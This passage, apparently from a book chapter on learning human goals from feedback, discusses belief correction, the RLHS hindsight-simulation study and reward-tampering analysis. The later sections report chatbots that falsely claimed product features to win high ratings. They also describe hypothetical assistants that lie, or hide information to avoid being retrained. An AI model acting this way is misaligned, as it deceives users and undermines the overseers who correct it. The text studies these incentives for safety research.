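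Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They asked undergraduates at New York University what they expected to earn with each possible major and how likely they were to graduate in it. They told the students the true figures for the population and asked again. Many students had overestimated or underestimated average earnings, and they adjusted their expectations about their own pay accordingly.

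Suppose a student's taste for major $k$ is $\gamma_k$ and the logarithm of the pay she expects from it is $x_k$. In a simplified version of their model, her stated chances of choosing $k$ and $j$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_j} = (\gamma_k - \gamma_j) + \alpha\,(x_k - x_j).$$

A student who loves economics may also expect it to pay well, so comparing different students makes pay look more important than it is. Comparing the same student before and after the information removes the tastes:

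$$\Delta\log\frac{P_k}{P_j} = \alpha\,\Delta(x_k - x_j).$$

Using the panel of answers, Wiswall and Zafar estimated average elasticities between 0.03 and 0.07, which means that a 10 per cent rise in the pay a student expects from a major raises her chance of choosing it by less than 1 per cent. Estimates from the first round of answers alone were much larger. They found that tastes were the dominant influence on which major students chose.

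They also estimated that the information was worth as much to the average student as a pay rise of at least 5.6 per cent, or $3,665 a year. That estimate relies on what the students expected after the correction, since most of the outcomes were still years away. Like the second equation, it also assumes that the information didn't change their tastes. A student who learns that historians earn little may decide that history is less respectable, and like it less.

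### Correcting beliefs before asking

Several philosophers have defined a person's good as what she would want if she knew the facts. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. By this definition, the commuter truly prefers the bridge even though she shows a preference for the road.

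Richard Brandt applied a similar test to desires themselves in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton instead considered what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The two tests can give different results. A commuter who knew everything about the bridge would not need an inspection report, but she would want her uninformed self to read one.

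All three accounts face the objection that information can change what people value as well as what they believe. Someone may enjoy sausages until she watches a film of how they are made in a factory. The film may have corrected a belief that mattered to her, or it may have put her off a food she had good reason to enjoy. Connie Rosati took this objection further in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), arguing that someone who had taken in everything about all the lives open to her might be so changed that the original person had no reason to accept her verdict.

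An observer needs much less than full information to infer a goal. He needs to correct one belief without disturbing the goal, and he can partly check whether he has succeeded. He could ask the commuter, before and after posting the notice at the footbridge, how long she would walk to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a fall on the wheel. If she says 1 minute both times, the notice has probably not changed how much she minds falling. A photograph of somebody in the stream would be more likely to change her answer than a bare number would.

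At the end of the survey by Miller and colleagues, interviewers told the women only that, on average, 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among women who had put their own risk below that figure, the stated risk rose by 23.5 percentage points, and the share who intended to use contraception in future rose by 4.4 points. The choice model predicted that such a change in belief would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

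This is encouraging, because the model assumes that information works only through beliefs. The comparison is inexact, since the women stated an intention and the model predicts use. There was also no control group that went without the message, so the researchers had to check whether women had changed their answers to please the interviewer. They estimated how beliefs affect intentions from answers given before the message and again from answers given after it. The two estimates should differ if the later answers were biased, and the researchers found no sign of this among women who had underestimated the risk.

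The result for women who had overestimated the risk is harder to explain. They lowered their estimates, but their intention to use contraception didn't fall. Miller and colleagues welcome this because the message did no harm. But if the message had changed only beliefs, a lower perceived risk should have made contraception slightly less attractive. Some of the women may have heard the message as advice, or the effect may have been too small to detect. The largest possible correction was from 100 per cent to 85, which would reduce intentions by only about 3 points at the rate found in the other group.

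People may also resist correction. Neither study found much resistance, but both gave people plain statistics that were unlikely to challenge beliefs they were attached to. The commuter might doubt the notice because she suspects the council of saving money on repairs. If she thinks the notice and her own estimate are equally likely to be right, her believed risk is halfway between 0.001 and 0.1, or 0.0505, and she now switches routes when the road takes 9.05 minutes. An observer who assumes that she fully believes the notice will calculate the cost of a fall as 5.05/0.001 = 5,050 points. If she had not seen the notice, assuming that she believed the risk was 0.001 would have given 10,000. The correction has removed half of her error, but his estimate is still about fifty times too high. He should ask her again what she believes before using her choices.

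A correction can create a false belief. After hearing the average, the women in Mozambique moved their estimates of their own risk towards it. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that most had been wrong about the population rather than aware of something special about themselves. But a woman who seldom sees her partner may have had good reason to expect a lower risk than average.

### Showing consequences before asking

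The commuter's belief about the bridge did not affect her judgement of a recording that ran until she reached the station, because the recording showed what had happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to chatbots that give advice. In ordinary RLHF, people rate the advice when the conversation ends, so they have to guess how well it will turn out. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a computer model first simulates what the person does next and what happens as a result, and the person rates the advice after seeing the outcome.

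If $U(s)$ is the total reward a person can expect when the true situation is $s$, the two kinds of rating approximate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim W}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the person believes after the conversation and $W$ is the simulator's estimate. The chatbot can influence $b$ by exaggerating, but not $W$ if the simulator never receives the conversation as evidence about the facts.

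In the main test, a chatbot advised customers who each had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, which the customers couldn't see. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

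A large language model played the customers and supplied the training comparisons. The table shows results for one small chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained by two methods: PPO, which uses a learned reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both columns use a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
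| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, ratings straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, yet they gave nearly perfect ratings. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the cheapest television and described it as having 8K resolution, although the product table listed no resolution for it.

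Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot that the team had trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | True score | Regret rate |
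|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so nobody could have told from them that one chatbot was leading people to buy the wrong things. The differences in true score and later rating were large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each). This is good evidence that people can approve of bad advice when they first get it, and that training on outcomes improves advice in this setting. It is weaker evidence about people's own goals, because the researchers assigned the requirements and nobody spent real money on a television.

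### What the simulation has to get right

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the simulator can be imperfect, because the chatbot cannot exploit its errors. When the small chatbot's own underlying model served as the simulator, PPO training still produced a positive true score, 0.12 instead of 0.18. But the outcome was easy to simulate here, since it depended mostly on whether a product had a listed feature.

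An error that the chatbot can't exploit can still mislead the person. Suppose a simulator shows the commuter what happens when she crosses the bridge, and it wrongly gives the bridge a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing. Her ratings will then favour the road, just as her choices did when the mistake was her own.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping it after $N$ further steps changes the difference in value between two pieces of advice by at most

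$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. If these are 1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, a 20-step simulation could still miss 1.1 points, more than the best single step is worth. With 50 steps, the limit falls to about 0.05. The bound assumes that the simulated steps are accurate, which usually gets harder to achieve the further ahead they go.

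People can also not know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight, which shows only the result of the purchase, told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so she could have discovered the mistake only from information about the products she did not buy.

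### Changing how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare clips by the score a learner assumes they use, and measured how much people's choices changed. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the score each intervention was meant to encourage, with and without the intervention.

| Intervention | Score encouraged | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
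| Showing each clip's score | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Showing each clip's score | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training people to use the score | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training people to use the score | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training in one game, choices in another | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training in one game, choices in another | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
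| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Rewording, in a game with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Rewording, in a game with random tunnels | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 |

Showing people the scores works, but a researcher can calculate them only if she already knows the person's goal. Training is more practical, and it moved people furthest towards partial return, which they used least on their own. Training in regret did not carry over to a second game, perhaps because it was tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale).

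These percentages are less certain than they look. Most of the groups were very small, and the significance tests treat each person's 50 or so answers as independent. The researchers also excluded many participants who had misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive. In the training experiment, they removed nine people each from the control group and the group that learned partial return, but only one from the group that learned regret, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

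The trained participants were also probably not reporting preferences. The researchers asked those who had learned partial return an arithmetic question: which path had "the highest score so far". Afterwards, these participants rated how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better. Their average was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), compared with 6.3 for people who had learned regret. So the partial-return group often gave answers they did not endorse.

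That isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to learn a goal, because the commuter's expectations don't affect her answers when she judges by partial return. Judging by regret would probably feel more natural to her, but her beliefs about the bridge would then affect her answers.

The experiments can't show whether training leaves people's own goals intact, because the researchers taught everyone the same rewards. With real goals, nobody could check whether people were adding up their own likes and dislikes or had adopted the trainer's. Training people to use partial return also produced answers from which it was hard to learn a good reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of determining the reward for each step from partial return. Showing people clips that end in the same state avoids some of these problems without telling them how to judge.

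### Systems that gain by changing what people believe

So far, the person's false beliefs have been an accident. A system that earns reward for approval may have a reason to create them.

Suppose a commuter rates a navigation assistant before she sets out, and the assistant earns more reward the better she expects her journey to be. If it recommends the road and says nothing else, she expects to lose 10 points. If it tells her the truth about the bridge and recommends crossing, she expects to lose 4.1. But if it falsely tells her that a new shortcut has cut the road to 2 minutes, and she believes it, she expects to lose only 2. The assistant therefore earns more by telling the truth than by staying silent, but it earns the most by lying, even though the lie leaves her on a road that still takes 10 minutes.

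Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out which designs allow this. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards, and other relevant variables, with an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. Even if such a path exists, the agent may not control the variable, because the effect may be too small or the agent may not discover it.

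In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used such diagrams to study agents that might interfere with their own reward functions. They treated the reward function that people intend as fixed. If people's judgement of what to reward depends on beliefs that the agent can change, several designs that looked safe acquire a new path:

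- An agent may treat people's feedback as direct evidence about the reward it should pursue. A path then runs from its actions through their beliefs to its reward, and it can gain by making them think that things are going well.
- An agent may pursue its present reward function while foreseeing that people will later revise it. It can then gain by keeping their beliefs as they are. A navigation system that has learned to favour the road would have a reason to hide the notice about the bridge, since the commuter would retrain it if she read the notice.
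- An agent may pursue its present reward function and plan as though nobody will ever revise it. The path disappears, but its plans can go wrong when a revision comes.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving an agent the reward it would have received if some delicate part of the world, such as a person's opinions, had developed without its influence, so that it has no incentive to change that part. To apply this method to beliefs, designers need to estimate what the person would have believed without the agent's influence. They also have to decide which kinds of influence to remove, because an assistant that gets no reward for changing beliefs has no reason to tell the commuter that the bridge is safe.

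Another approach is to train a new agent from scratch on each round of feedback, so that the agent whose behaviour people saw gains nothing from influencing them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their language model in each round, though for other reasons.

This removes the incentive to manipulate later feedback, but it doesn't remove mistakes already in the data. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on comparisons that simulated customers had already supplied, so the chatbots could not influence those customers' beliefs during training. The chatbots still learned to mislead, because the customers had approved of misleading answers and the training rewarded similar ones. A diagram can show that an agent has nothing to gain from changing people's minds during training even though the reward it has been given already favours deception.

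The same analysis applies to attempts to correct beliefs. The women in Mozambique heard a figure from the World Health Organization, and the researchers wanted to learn their beliefs rather than win their approval. But if the navigation assistant wrote the notice about the bridge and then collected the commuter's ratings, the notice would affect her beliefs and therefore her ratings, which would decide the assistant's reward.
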